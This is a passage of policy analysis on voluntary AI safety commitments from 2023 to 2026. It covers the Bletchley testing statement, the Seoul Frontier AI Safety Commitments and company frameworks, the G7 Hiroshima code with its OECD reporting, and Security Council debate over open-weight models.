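Sunak's session on the second day produced the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the chair. The governments that supported it were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, along with the European Union. The supporting companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind (listed separately from Google), Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

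Clifford gave the MPs two reasons for bringing states into testing. The first was that companies do not know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them, because much of that knowledge is secret. The second was that companies had less and less time to test. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, when the company had no serious competitor. Clifford expected very strong pressure to release GPT-4's successor early, because testing delays sales.

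The governments took on most of the tasks in the statement. They accepted an increasing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their own countries, before and after release. They planned to invest in public testing, share results with other countries where a model would be used, and work towards common standards. Phrases such as "depending on their circumstances" and "where possible" qualify most of this. The developers accepted responsibility for devising and running safety tests and for reducing the risks they found, which most of them said they were already doing.

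British officials described a firmer agreement. According to the UK government's summary of the summit, the companies agreed to support independent evaluation of the next version of their models, and those present committed to letting Britain's new AI Safety Institute test models before release. Sunak spoke of a "historic agreement" in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. When Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked Clifford whether the developers had agreed to give full access to their models, he referred her to the statement and said they had agreed to the access required to test for extreme national security risks. The statement does not contain the word "access", any date, any penalty, or any undertaking by a named company to give a model to a named institution.

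Clifford acknowledged that the agreement was not binding. He told Butler that in theory the companies "can renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed they had entered into it in good faith. He also said that three leading laboratories had agreed during the summer to give the British testers access, and that the two sides were still negotiating the details because of commercial secrets and security. Britain wanted to test each model in the form that the public would use, without the company recording what the testers typed. It was not asking for the weights.

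It was also unclear what would happen if a test went badly. Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the committee, told PoliticsHome that a government that found something dangerous would have to act, "but the mechanism for acting has not been determined". Participants at Bletchley had discussed some mechanisms, including requiring developers to prove a powerful model safe before releasing it. Several also thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. The participants left these ideas to later summits.

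China had no part in the testing statement, although Alibaba and Tencent were listed as attendees. Clifford denied any disagreement. He said Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and Western ones did not serve customers inside it, so the two groups worked under separate jurisdictions. He also said security testing needed a level of trust that Britain did not have with China. These reasons were practical, but they meant that the governments and companies that agreed on testing were mostly those that already worked together.

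### The unions' letter and the organisers' answer

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter calling the event "a missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents most British unions, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. Amnesty International, Mozilla and the main American and European union federations were among the signatories, according to Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*.

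The signatories objected to the summit's subject and its guest list, which they thought were connected. They described a closed event preoccupied with remote dangers from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Meanwhile, they wrote, algorithms were already getting people fired or unfairly profiling them for loans. On this view, the makers of a technology who help define its dangers will probably prefer future dangers that only they have the expertise to manage.

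Eleven organisations that did attend published a second letter, according to Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*. They called for regulation of well-established harms, such as software that sets workers' pay or decides who receives social benefits (Center for Democracy & Technology, *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique*, 2023). Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, who had chaired the roundtable on harm to society, told the magazine that rule-making should be independent and "not an opportunity for capture by companies". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, was suspicious because so many companies had readily accepted a risk-based approach, and she wanted governments to start from people's rights.

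The organisers had several answers. Before the summit, the government had held or joined 24 events with businesses, academics and charities. Its account of these events, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), acknowledges that places at the summit were limited. Emran Mian, the senior official who gave evidence with Clifford, told the MPs that the split between campaigners worried about the present and companies worried about extinction was "massively oversold", and pointed to the published list of civil society guests. Clifford added that one of the opening presentations, on bias, had shown a model giving less ambitious advice to a user whose words suggested a working-class background.

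These answers deal fairly well with the complaint about subject matter. One of the four roundtables on risk was about harm to society, and its participants called some of the effects an existential threat to democracy and human rights. The answers do much less to address the complaint about who was there. The official list includes no trade unions, although the TUC alone represented 5.5 million workers. Van Huffelen also wanted unions at future summits, and some participants in the government's own consultation had also warned of regulatory capture.

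Clifford himself belonged to the business world he was dealing with, as he ran a firm that invests in founders of technology companies. When Butler asked why he was not joining the AI Safety Institute, Clifford said he had "patient, but not infinitely patient, shareholders".

### Sixteen companies in Seoul

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met by video on the first day, and ministers met in Seoul on the second. The two governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day. All sixteen signatories were companies. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Naver and Samsung Electronics were from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, and Mistral AI from France. Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese signatory.

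Governments also issued their own texts. The European Union and the leaders of the ten countries that had taken part in the Bletchley testing session agreed to the Seoul Declaration, which the Australian Government published as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China, set a goal of developing shared risk thresholds before the next summit, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

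| Document | Date | Who agreed to it | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | A shared view of the risks |
| Statement on testing | 2 November 2023 | Ten countries, the EU and nine developers | Testing before and after release |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies | Thresholds, published frameworks, and a promise to stop in extreme cases |
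| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU | International cooperation on AI |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | An aim to develop shared risk thresholds |

Anthropic and OpenAI already had policies of the kind the commitments required. For companies such as Samsung or Zhipu, the commitments could mean writing such a policy for the first time. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Anna Makanju of OpenAI cited her company's existing framework and particularly welcomed the room to refine it. The sixteen companies had accepted the same text, but they did not all have the same dangers in mind. In the same announcement, Aidan Gomez of Cohere stressed disinformation, data security and bias, and wanted companies to put most effort into the problems most likely to occur.

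### Thresholds, frameworks and the promise to stop

The full text, which the policy database AGORA holds as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs and centres on the risk threshold, the point at which a severe risk from a model would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced it. Anthropic's level 3 works roughly this way. Each company sets its own thresholds, explains how it chose them and gives examples of situations that would cross them. The company should take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government "as appropriate". It should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

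The companies did not agree on a common threshold. One company might set its limit at a model that could guide a complete novice through making a biological weapon. It could then keep its commitment and still release a model that only saves a trained biologist six months of work. A stricter company would have to hold back the same model. Zeng Yi seems to have had this problem in mind when he said in the British press release that thresholds needed to be interoperable. The ministers' plan for shared thresholds also addressed it.

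Each company also had to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. It had to cover how the company assesses risks, where its thresholds lie, what it does to stay below them and what happens if a model reaches one. A company could leave out details that would increase risk or give away too many commercial secrets, but it was supposed to share more with trusted parties such as its home government. It also had to explain how outsiders take part in assessing its models, "if at all", so a company could comply by writing that they take no part.

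The strongest promise is in the fourth paragraph. In the extreme, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. A dangerous model could cause harm even if the company never deployed it, because someone could steal the weights or the company's own staff could misuse it. By including development, the signatories accepted that they might have to abandon a model before completing it.

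The company decides whether this condition applies, because it sets the threshold, measures the risk and judges whether its safeguards are sufficient. The introduction also allows the signatories' approaches to all eight paragraphs to "evolve in the future", provided the signatories publish the changes and the reasons for them.

The Seoul text is weaker on outside testing than the British account of Bletchley. Companies should "consider", as appropriate, the results of external evaluations by independent testers or their home governments. They committed to external red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but did not promise to let any government examine a model before release.

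Bengio welcomed the commitments and said that regulation would obviously have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought they helped lay the foundation for national laws. In ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*, experts argued that promises would have limited effect and again called for stronger legislation.

### Who published a framework

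On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the British government added new signatories to the list of companies that had signed the Seoul commitments. MLex (2025) reported that they included more Chinese companies, among them MiniMax, a developer backed by Alibaba and Tencent. A month earlier, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had noted that Chinese firms had made very similar promises in a separate domestic pledge, and had suggested that more of them might sign the Seoul commitments before the Paris summit.

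METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025) has the clearest count of what followed. According to METR, twenty companies had signed the commitments by then and twelve had published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR is an American non-profit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. It is independent of the companies, but it grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Amodei credited at Bletchley with first suggesting such policies.

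Two of the companies that had published frameworks, Nvidia and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, were not original signatories, so only ten of the first sixteen had published. About a month after the deadline, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu were still missing from the list. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates each had one company that had published and one that had not. No Chinese company had published a framework, although the British government had celebrated the wider range of signatories in Seoul and again just before Paris.

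Ten out of sixteen is a reasonable result for a voluntary promise with no penalty, and the ten included the best-known American laboratories. No major company had published such a policy before September 2023. The deadline probably helped, because it gave campaigners and journalists a date on which to ask for the document.

METR compared the frameworks and found that nine set capability thresholds, meaning specific abilities that would trigger extra safeguards. One of the nine came from Magic, which was not among the original sixteen companies, so only eight of those sixteen had published such a framework. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had not set any capability thresholds. This did not necessarily breach the commitments, which also allow companies to define thresholds by estimates of risk, by safeguards or by the setting in which people use a model. Cohere and Nvidia concentrated on risks in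 particular fields of use instead of solely on catastrophes, which is consistent with what Gomez had said in Seoul. xAI and Magic relied heavily on scores in standard tests. Outsiders can check such scores more easily, but their value depends on whether the test captures the danger.

METR's comparison covers what the companies wrote, and is weaker evidence of what they do. Outsiders can rarely observe whether a signatory has kept its promise to stop a dangerous project, because companies have no obligation to disclose that they cancelled one and good reason to keep quiet if they should have but did not.

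### Access before release

The first public dispute over whether companies had kept their commitments concerned the Bletchley statement. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of four major developers had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access to unreleased models they had agreed to. When Computer Weekly asked the government whether voluntary promises were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones, a spokesperson replied that the agreements in Seoul "speak for themselves".

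Whether the three companies broke their word depends on which British document one reads. According to the official summary, companies at the summit committed to letting the institute test their models before release. In the statement itself, each government takes responsibility for models developed in its own country, and most of the companies were American. A Californian company could therefore argue that it was obliged to cooperate with Britain in general, but not to provide a particular model by a particular date. The organisers had left this vague at the November summit, where more exact wording might have led some companies not to agree.

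Access improved for at least some models. Later in 2024 the British institute and its new American counterpart published the results of their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in cybersecurity, biology and other areas. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to submit models to government testers. Speaking in San Francisco soon after the results came out, Amodei described the companies' promises as a patchwork of voluntary, self-imposed guidelines and said that "we absolutely have to make the testing mandatory", though he urged care over how to do it, The Edge Singapore reported. A year earlier, at Bletchley, he had offered company policies to governments as a prototype for regulation.

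### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

When the Paris summit met in February 2025, Anthropic welcomed commitments to safety plans from more than sixteen companies and noted that its own policy had been the first. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause. That November, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and its co-signatories cited this decision in a statement calling Anthropic unsafe, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

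Anthropic's original pledge, published in September 2023, lasted about two years and five months. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, summarised it in the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*. She said that if Anthropic believed its tools had outgrown its ability to control them, it would "stop building them". Amodei had told governments much the same at Bletchley.

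The institute gives competition as the motive in its headline, and this is a serious argument. If one laboratory stops and its rivals continue, one of them will still build the dangerous model, and the cautious company will lose money and influence it might have used to make the others safer. But this was already true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Amodei then hoped for a "race to the top" in which companies and countries would improve on one another's rules. The Seoul commitments should have made the problem easier, because a company that stops is at less of a disadvantage if its competitors have promised to stop at a similar point. That works only if each company believes the others will keep their promises, and nobody was able to check.

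It is unclear whether Anthropic broke its Seoul commitment. On a strict reading, a company that will no longer halt development unilaterally has withdrawn its promise not to develop a model whose risks it cannot contain. On a looser reading, the introduction to the commitments lets signatories revise their approach to that promise if they publish their reasons. The sixteen companies named no one to decide which reading is correct.

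## The G7 code of conduct and the OECD reports

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, G7 leaders issued a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code was voluntary, like the Seoul commitments that followed, but governments wrote it. They later asked the OECD to collect reports from companies on how they apply the code, and by the end of November 2026 the OECD had published 60 such reports. The whole effort is known as the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP).

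### The code of October 2023

According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology, G7 leaders began the process at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, during Japan's presidency, because generative AI was spreading so quickly. The code encourages developers to take eleven actions, including finding and reducing risks throughout a system's life, reporting publicly, helping people recognise AI-generated content and working on technical standards. Unlike the Seoul text, it does not ask a company to set a threshold at which it would stop.

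In a statement issued with the code, the G7 leaders (2023) told their ministers to finish a wider policy framework by the end of the year. The ministers were to consult companies, academics, civil society and other governments, including those of developing economies, but the code had already been published. The ministers adopted the framework in December with the code as part of it. Companies may well have influenced the code through their own governments, but it is hard to show that they changed any of the eleven actions.

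### Companies help to write the questions

In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, G7 ministers meeting in Trento promised to monitor how organisations applied the code, and the G7 asked the OECD to work out how to do this. The OECD drafted a questionnaire with help from some of the organisations that might have to answer it. Twenty organisations in ten countries tested it between 9 July and 6 September, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024).

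Companies had a clearer role in the reporting framework than in the code. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025), which the business federations issued as the first reports came due, describes the OECD as "informed by leading AI developers" in designing the framework, which it calls a monitoring mechanism. The developers therefore helped design the system for monitoring them, although academics and civil society groups also commented.

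It is harder to tell which edits the companies obtained. The finished questionnaire is compatible with several other risk management systems, so a multinational company can reuse work it has already done. Companies had an interest in this, but so did governments that wanted their rules to be compatible.

The OECD opened the framework on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. The OECD (2025) announced that thirteen companies had already pledged to report. Six were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) and seven were Japanese. All thirteen filed that year, although Amazon was about six months late. That is a better record than the Seoul signatories had with their safety frameworks, but a questionnaire is much easier to complete than a safety framework.

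### How the reporting works

Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI could file a report if it was based in an OECD country, another country that has adopted the OECD's AI principles, or a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that has since combined its work with the OECD's work on AI. The original form had 39 questions in seven sections, covering risk identification, risk management and information security, public documentation of AI systems, internal governance and incidents, labelling of AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society.

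The OECD publishes every answer in full under the responding organisation's name and tells organisations to leave out anything confidential. Governments reading the reports therefore get the same information as journalists and competitors, whereas under the Seoul commitments home governments were supposed to get more detail.

Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an organisation attests that its report is accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff then confirm that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They may ask for more information privately, but they "will not assess or verify the substance".

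The OECD lists organisations that complete a report, with their logos, under what it calls the HAIP Brand. It can remove an organisation that gave inaccurate information, acted inconsistently with its report or went more than a year without filing. OECD staff do not look for the first two problems, so removal on those grounds depends on someone outside the OECD noticing them. A company that loses its listing pays no fine and can keep selling its models.

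### Three answers to one question

The first question on the form is how an organisation defines and classifies AI risks, including "unreasonable" ones. A government might want to know this because it is relevant to what a company would refuse to release.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers in a single sentence, which refers the reader to the Transparency Hub, a section of the company's website. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question in several paragraphs. OpenAI rates its models for dangerous capabilities, and must have sufficient safeguards before releasing a model rated "High" or further developing one rated "Critical". It also lists eight areas of concern, ranging from help with biological attacks to unfair treatment of some groups of users. Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency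 Report* (2025) begins by describing the company's method, which is to map risks through research and expert consultation, sort them into a taxonomy and revise the taxonomy as the technology changes.

OpenAI's answer describes two danger levels and what the company has promised to do at each. An official could use this to ask later whether a particular model had reached "High" and which safeguards OpenAI had added. But the answer does not cover what a model must be able to do to get that rating, who at OpenAI decides, how much protection is sufficient or how any existing model scored. The opening of Google's answer explains how the company thinks about risk but gives no limit.

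Anthropic's answer is the least informative on its own, but its report links to the company's safety policy, which defines the AI safety levels that Amodei presented at Bletchley. An official who followed the links could learn more about Anthropic's limits than they could learn about OpenAI's from OpenAI's answer. But Anthropic can change its website at any time, and the OECD's copy of the report contains only links to the policy. Ten months after filing, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and nobody could have reconstructed the earlier policy from the OECD's copy.

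The two companies' reports differ just as much on testing. OpenAI reported that more than 100 outside testers, who between them spoke 45 languages, had tried to make its GPT-4o model misbehave before release. It also named the American and British AI safety institutes among those that had tested its models. Anthropic again referred readers to its website. Both companies answered "yes" when asked whether they use incident reports to help identify risks, but a government can learn almost nothing from those answers, even though they are directly comparable.

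Bogen and colleagues counted 10 pages in Anthropic's report, 28 in Google's, 30 in OpenAI's and 60 in Microsoft's. These lengths show how differently the companies interpreted the same instructions, but they are a poor guide to openness when one company copies out its policies and another links to them.

### Who has reported

The OECD published 25 reports in 2025 and another 35 in 2026 up to the end of November.

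| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **25** | **35** |

Ten reports from organisations in France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, account for the whole increase. The French organisations include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Malt, a marketplace for freelance workers, but not Mistral, the country's best-known AI developer.

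Meta and xAI have not filed either. No Chinese developer has filed, probably for a different reason. Meta, xAI and Mistral are based in G7 countries and could have filed at any time, but China belonged to none of the eligible groups when the framework opened, so its companies could not have taken part. Of the sixteen companies that first signed the Seoul commitments, only Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have filed a report. Filers outside that group include Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, which has filed twice.

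At least fifteen of the organisations that reported in 2025 reported again in 2026, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and SoftBank had not by the end of November, although the rules call for a report at least every twelve months.

### What the first reports contained

In September 2025 the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, an analysis of the first 20 submissions. Its main conclusion was that many organisations were developing "increasingly sophisticated methods" to evaluate and reduce risks, such as attacking their own models to find weaknesses and using AI tools to study how models behave (OECD, 2025). The submissions are fairly good evidence that companies use these methods, or at least want the public to think so. They are weaker evidence of improvement, because there was no earlier round to compare them with.

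The OECD also found that organisations identified risks in very different ways. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, attributed this partly to the questionnaire's loose format. Hersey also noted that the organisations often cited European Union legislation as influencing their approach. Some of the conduct described in these voluntary reports may therefore be due more to laws that bind the companies than to the G7 code.

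Bogen and colleagues were more critical after reading 24 of the reports. They found that most answers were general and hard to verify. Organisations described tests but rarely gave error rates or scores, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. Some developers of large models gave less specific information than others and relied on documents they had already published, even though they had the staff to answer in detail and faced the most public scrutiny.

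These criticisms are more convincing because the study's backers had little reason to encourage them. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all donate to Brookings, and one of the study's ten authors had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time it came out. The study states that donations did not influence its findings, and it supports the framework overall.

### The 2026 revision

The OECD tested a second version of the questionnaire in the spring of 2026 and launched it in late May, a few weeks before the heads of several AI companies met the G7 leaders. More than 50 companies had pledged to complete it, according to the OECD (2026).

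Feedback from companies had its most visible effect at this stage. After the first round, companies had told the OECD they were unsure whether to describe the whole organisation or particular AI systems, and whether to answer as developers or as users of other companies' models. Smaller firms struggled with questions about training data and research that only a large developer could answer. The new form is simpler and combines tick-boxes with written answers. The OECD also added questions on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

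According to Bogen and colleagues, companies had also objected to a proposal from University of Tokyo researchers to rank or score the reports. The OECD still does not grade the reports or check their contents. The objections may not have caused this, since the OECD had not promised to do either. But the revision made reporting easier without making it riskier for a company with weak practices.

The tick-boxes make the answers easier to count. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* examined 31 reports that organisations had submitted between June and September, and found that 26 of the organisations build or deploy agents. Twenty of those 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight, one of them a business with fewer than ten employees, described assessing the whole system (including the tools an agent can use and the data it can reach) and not just the model.

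Using those figures, a government could ask the six organisations that reported no specific practice why they had none, or model its own guidance on the approach of the eight. The figures do not show whether any of the practices work. The OECD plans a fuller analysis of the reports it receives by 15 January 2027, a cut-off extended from 1 September 2026, according to its *Inside AI risk management*.

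### Arguments over self-reporting

Supporters of the framework argue that a single form used in several countries costs companies less than a separate one for each government and makes their answers easier to compare. Salesforce, which sells software to businesses and has filed in both rounds, made a similar argument on the OECD's website in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. A business customer choosing between AI suppliers can look up how each one claims to manage risk. Salesforce has a commercial interest in this because its report can help it win such customers, but that does not make the reports less useful to them.

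Filing a report may also change the organisation that files it. *Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, records that participants told the OECD the exercise had brought internal benefits. Bogen and colleagues give examples, such as finding gaps in a company's policies and settling who is responsible for what. These benefits are plausible, particularly for firms that had never written down their practices, but they matter less for Anthropic or OpenAI, which already had detailed policies and staff to write them.

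Companies describe themselves in these reports, so one with poor safeguards and a good writer can produce a better report than a careful company that is short of time. Bogen and colleagues respond to this objection by saying that the framework's designers meant it to document and compare practices, not to judge how well they work. They also suggest that each organisation could state which parts of its report an independent auditor had checked, when, and what the auditor found. Officials would then know which claims rest on the company's word alone, and the OECD would not have to inspect anyone.

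Organisations also face no penalty for not filing a report. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped to shape the framework had filed one when Bogen and colleagues counted. Bogen and colleagues prefer rewards to penalties, and propose that governments and large customers take good reports into account when they buy AI systems or award funding. This might persuade a company that wants public contracts, but it would do little to persuade one that thinks it would lose more by describing its practices than by saying nothing.

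Poorer countries have a different complaint, that seven rich countries and the European Union wrote the code. The G7 has responded by recruiting governments to its Friends Group, whose members endorse the Hiroshima principles but joined after the G7 had finished the text. The group had grown to 66 countries by March 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American campaign group.

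Companies from many Friends Group countries could not report under the framework either. Bogen and colleagues found that the eligibility rules excluded organisations from 13 of these countries, including Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. The excluded organisations included G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, the two Emirati developers that had signed the Seoul commitments. The position of three other members, Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, was uncertain because they belong to the EU, which has adopted the OECD's principles. Bogen and colleagues recommended opening the framework to every country in the group. None of the reports published by the end of November 2026 came from the 13 excluded countries, and the only organisation from the Global South to have filed in either year was Infosys, an Indian information technology company.

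## Company speakers disagree and Washington rejects global rules, December 2024 to September 2025

On 19 December 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the UN Security Council that the main AI models should be free for anyone to download and adapt. He also said there was no evidence that current AI was much more dangerous than search engines or textbooks. Seventeen months earlier, Clark had warned the council that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

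### LeCun's case for open models

The United States held the Council's presidency that month, and Antony Blinken, the Secretary of State, chaired the meeting. According to Security Council Report, the United States asked in its concept note how states could reduce AI's risks without creating a patchwork of rules that hampered innovation and kept the benefits from developing countries. Similarly, LeCun ended his speech by asking governments to unify their regulations so that nothing would hinder open models.

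The United Nations' verbatim record, *9821st meeting* (2024), shows that Blinken introduced LeCun as both Meta's chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University. China and Guyana thanked him as a professor, though much of his speech defended a strategy that Meta had adopted for its products.

LeCun expected everyone to have a staff of AI assistants within a decade, reached through phones and smart glasses. People would then get nearly all their information through AI, so he thought the assistants had to be varied enough to represent every culture. He also said many governments would not accept a handful of companies controlling their citizens' "digital diet". He wanted data centres around the world to jointly train a foundation model, a large general-purpose model, on cultural material in all languages. Anyone would be able to download it for free, and local developers could fine-tune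 it for their own societies.

As evidence of demand, he said that people had downloaded Llama, Meta's family of models, 650 million times since mid-2023 and published 85,000 models derived from it. He also argued that infrastructure software always ends up open source, and said that the software behind the internet and mobile networks was entirely open source. That was an exaggeration, since equipment makers sell plenty of proprietary network software. The download figures are better evidence, but they show that developers wanted a free model and are little help in judging whether free models are safe.

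LeCun said that foundation models needed rigorous testing and that open platforms had historically been more secure than proprietary ones. The usual explanation is that more people can find and fix flaws in published code, but a model's weights are much harder to inspect than code. Once people have copies of the weights, the developer cannot recall them or stop anyone from training the safeguards away.

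He also thought predictions of a flood of AI disinformation had been overblown. He said current systems had no persistent memory, did not understand the real world and could not really reason or plan. He expected machines to surpass human intelligence, probably in the next decade or two, but said they would remain under control because guardrails would shape their behaviour as unbreakable laws would shape ours. He did not explain how engineers would build such guardrails. His description of AI's limits was soon out of date, because by 2026 many companies were using AI agents to plan and carry out long tasks.

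### What Meta and Anthropic stood to gain

Meta, which also made the smart glasses, earns most of its money from advertising, so it could give Llama away at little cost to its main business. Outside developers improved the technology, as LeCun told the Council, and those who built on Llama had less reason to pay Meta's competitors. Restrictions on downloadable models would have hurt Meta far more than Anthropic, which kept its models on its own servers. If AI is about as dangerous as a textbook, governments have little reason to impose such restrictions.

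Clark's 2023 advice had suited Anthropic about as well. The company sold access to its models and could change or withdraw one if users discovered a dangerous ability. It could also afford the tests that Clark recommended.

| Subject | Anthropic, July 2023 | Meta, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A model that helps a biologist may also help someone make a weapon | No evidence of a much greater threat than search engines and textbooks |
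| Control | Developers do not understand their models, and some abilities appear only after release | Future systems will obey their guardrails |
| Powerful companies | So few firms build these systems that the arrangement is fragile | Free models will keep a few firms from controlling what people read |
| Testing | Governments need the capacity to test models | Models need rigorous testing, with no stated role for governments |
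| Main request | Investment in tests and standards | Shared data and computers, and rules that do not hinder open models |

The two companies' speakers agreed that too few firms controlled AI and that someone should test the models. They disagreed so sharply about the size of the present danger that a diplomat who heard only one of them would have had a poor idea of what experts thought. Neither was necessarily insincere, and LeCun had defended open research long before Llama existed.

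A company's business model does not fully predict its position either. OpenAI and Google sell access to closed models, as Anthropic does, but in 2026 they joined Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and dozens of other companies in a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei said he had never advocated a ban and rejected accusations that Anthropic wanted to protect its business from competition.

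### How the Council members replied

The other outside briefer in December 2024 was Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University. She also objected to the concentration of AI in a few very large corporations and selected countries. As a remedy, she asked governments to fund basic research, train people and invest in AI as well as regulate it. She also proposed an international research institute that would pool countries' resources and set norms for responsible development. Li described spatial intelligence to the Council as her latest research, but neither she nor Blinken mentioned World Labs, the start-up she had recently co-founded in that field.

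Some members described the dangers very differently from LeCun, though none discussed open models or challenged his comparison with textbooks. Sierra Leone's ambassador, Michael Imran Kanu, said that AI-enabled disinformation could destabilise fragile societies in Africa, where digital infrastructure was still developing. According to the United Nations transcript, South Korea's delegate warned that threats could come from AI outside human control as well as from people abusing it.

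Kanu endorsed the African Union's view that people's well-being should come before "the interests of technology companies or military objectives". He wanted poorer countries to have their own experts, regulators and legal institutions as well as access to the technology. Algeria's ambassador, Amar Bendjama, said the AI gap between rich and poor countries was a matter of sovereignty. He asked for international bodies on AI security in which developing countries would be "equal architects", and for a binding framework against the unlawful use of military AI. States had just agreed on a draft convention against cybercrime in talks that Algeria chaired, and Bendjama took this as proof that they could still negotiate such agreements.

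Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, speaking for Guyana, was most interested in a proposed global fund for AI, because small developing states might otherwise miss the benefits. She was also concerned about weapons that select their own targets. She urged the Council to consider how to advance the recommendations speakers made that day, which would have included LeCun's.

Mozambique's foreign minister, Verónica Macamo Dlhovo, said that electricity grids had taken 50 years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT only two months. She said diplomats therefore had much less time to make policy and should anticipate problems. Like Bendjama, she called for legally binding standards on AI in armed conflict. She also asked for technology transfer and more training for women and young people.

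LeCun's proposal would have partly helped these countries. A ministry in Maputo could adapt a free model to local languages without paying for a licence or sending its data abroad. But it would still need computers, electricity and trained staff, and a free model would give it no influence over international rules. LeCun wanted supercomputers in several regions, but did not say who should pay for them and pledged nothing on Meta's behalf. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, said that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon were planning to invest about $250 billion in AI infrastructure.

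Blinken said that the G7 had expanded the safety promises American companies made to the White House into its code of conduct. He then told the Council's members that they had to help "set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI". Neither LeCun nor Clark had asked for enforcement. A month later, Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president.

### Growth and safety at the Paris summit

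On his first day in office, Trump revoked a Biden order that had required developers of AI systems posing serious risks to give the government their safety test results, Computer Weekly noted. Three weeks later, on 10 and 11 February 2025, governments and companies met in Paris for the third AI summit. France had told the Security Council in December that the summit would help create a common framework for governing AI and would examine market concentration.

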